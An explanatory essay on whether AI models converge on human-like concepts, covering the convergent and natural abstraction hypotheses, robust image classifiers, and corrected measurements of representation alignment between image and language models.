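*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares shared concepts to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move quickly through water, although their ancestors were very different. But the shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses hunt in the sea too, but look nothing like sharks. The hypothesis predicts that learners will share concepts when they have similar data, goals and pressures, and a limited range of workable solutions. On this view, shared concepts alone don't show that those concepts belong to the world itself.

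The essay's main example is image classifiers, which usually label photographs as people do. But a barely visible change to a picture of an apple can make a classifier confidently identify it as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give the same answer for copies of each image at several resolutions. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For instance, the changes that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the cloud's white areas as snow. The changes that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made the animal green and gave it spikes.

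According to the essay, this shows that human-like visual concepts depend on a design that handles different scales consistently. The example does not compare networks of different sizes, so it does not show what a larger classifier would learn. It may still support the original claim about information rate. A low-resolution copy contains fewer bits, so requiring the same answer from it discourages the network from relying on fine patterns. If this is why the concepts became more human-like, restricting the information had that effect without making the network smaller.

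The example also shows how a large system could depart from human concepts without working at a lower level of abstraction. Two concepts of an apple can match on almost every ordinary photograph but differ on an image optimised to look as much like an apple as possible. A system that strongly pursues a goal may seek out such extreme cases.

One commenter on the essay objected that it does not clearly separate features of the world from abstractions that many learners use under similar pressures. The commenter argued that almost every learner faces the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. If so, the natural and convergent hypotheses make similar predictions for capable systems. The classifiers had a narrow task, and the natural abstraction hypothesis allows narrow systems to differ, but they still seem to count against the commenter's argument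 because they also had to predict well with limited resources.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a concept depends on how a learner describes its data. Two colours can be close together when measured by red, green and blue but far apart when measured by hue, saturation and lightness. If a concept is a cluster of similar things, learners that measure similarity differently may form different concepts.

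A defender of natural abstractions replied with an example in which points are drawn from two sources and then distorted until they form no visible clusters. The shortest way to describe the points is still as draws from two sources, and this remains true under most changes of coordinates. The example shows that a concept can still apply when the data is described differently, but not that a particular learner would find it.

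Another commenter suggested training one learner on another's answers and testing whether the two generalise in the same way. To study the effect of size, researchers could train increasingly large networks on people's answers, then compare the networks' answers with people's on unusual new cases. If disagreement grew with network size, it would suggest that larger networks had moved away from human concepts, although researchers would need to check that the networks were not just making mistakes.

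### Why larger models might become more alike

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues report that image models and language models measure the distances between items more similarly as the models get larger. They think the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their capacity argument assumes there is a best way to predict the data. Small networks of different designs can represent different limited sets of functions, so each ends up with its own approximation. Larger networks can represent more functions and are more likely to come close to the best one. If two networks' predictions are each within ε of the best prediction, they are within 2ε of each other. For example, a few straight segments and a staircase with a few steps approximate a smooth curve in visibly different ways. With thousands of each, the two approximations almost coincide.

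This argument requires enough data and successful training, and it applies most directly to a network's predictions. Networks can make the same predictions with different internal methods, such as the clock and pizza algorithms. Huh and colleagues' argument about simplicity partly addresses this problem, because a bias towards simple solutions would reduce the number of methods that large networks are likely to learn.

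As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, researchers consider two models aligned if they place similar items close together. To compare an image model with a language model, they show pictures to the first and give the matching captions to the second. For each picture i, they find its k nearest neighbours in the image model, N_A(i), and the k nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model, N_B(i). The alignment score is the average overlap over n pairs:

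(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

If three of the ten nearest neighbours are the same for a picture of a dog and its caption, that pair scores 0.3.

### Correcting for width and depth

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison on 1,024 pictures and captions, using 204 pairings of an image model with a language model. They found that increasing a model's width or depth can raise similarity scores even when the two representations are unrelated.

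The effect of width is largest for scores that compare the overall arrangement of the items, such as centred kernel alignment. With many dimensions and few examples, random numbers can seem to vary together. If two unrelated representations have d_x and d_y independent dimensions, each with variance 1, the expected sum of their squared covariances is

d_x d_y / (n − 1).

After scaling, the score expected by chance still grows roughly in proportion to d/n, the width divided by the number of examples. This ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the comparison. The neighbour score expected by chance does not depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 examples.

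Deeper models give more opportunities for a high score by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. After each shuffle, they recalculated the similarity of every pair of layers and kept the highest score. They then set a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time, and converted each original score s into

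max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

A score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language models' performance ranking, before and after this correction.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (overall arrangement) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall arrangement) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
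| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better language models agreed more with the image models about which items were close together, but not more about the exact distances between nearby items. Gröger and colleagues found that the corrected scores for overall arrangement did not rise systematically, although correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are compatible with a weak trend. In a similar test with videos, agreement about neighbours rose with language-model ability only for the larger video models.

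These results support a narrower version of the Platonic hypothesis, but they do not isolate the effect of size, because the ranking was based on the language models' performance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity probably do not explain all of the alignment, because every representation also depends on the data the model receives.

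*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that larger models may appear more aligned because they offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Shuffling the captions corrects for matches that arise by chance, but not for a superficial pattern present in both the pictures and the captions. The paper suggests that future versions of the hypothesis may need tests based on how models use their representations.

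### Agreement about neighbours does not reveal the level

Two models could have perfectly matching neighbours whether both represented every hair in a photograph of a dog or only broad kinds of animal. Captions make the level of abstraction even harder to determine. A person might write "a dog on a beach" but would not list the position of every hair, so the comparison can detect agreement only about information related to what people chose to write. A higher score suggests that the models share more of this information, but the image model may also keep a great deal of detail that is not in the caption.

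Researchers could learn more by using pictures whose closest matches depend on the level of abstraction. For example, they might compare a photograph of an oak in summer with one of an oak in winter and one of a green building that resembles the summer oak in colour and texture. If larger models increasingly grouped the two oaks together, that would suggest they rely more on the kind of object, whereas increasingly grouping the summer oak with the building would suggest they rely more on surface detail.

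Comparing models with people would test more directly whether the models use human concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* argues that if models and brains both approach the same representation of reality, larger models should match recordings of brain activity more closely. Even a close match could reflect simple features of the words as well as their meanings.

Convergence among current models also cannot rule out Olah's conjecture that concepts become more human-like until models reach about human-level performance, and become alien only after that. The language models in Gröger and colleagues' comparison came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are much less capable than the best current systems, so the results do not test what happens beyond human-level performance.
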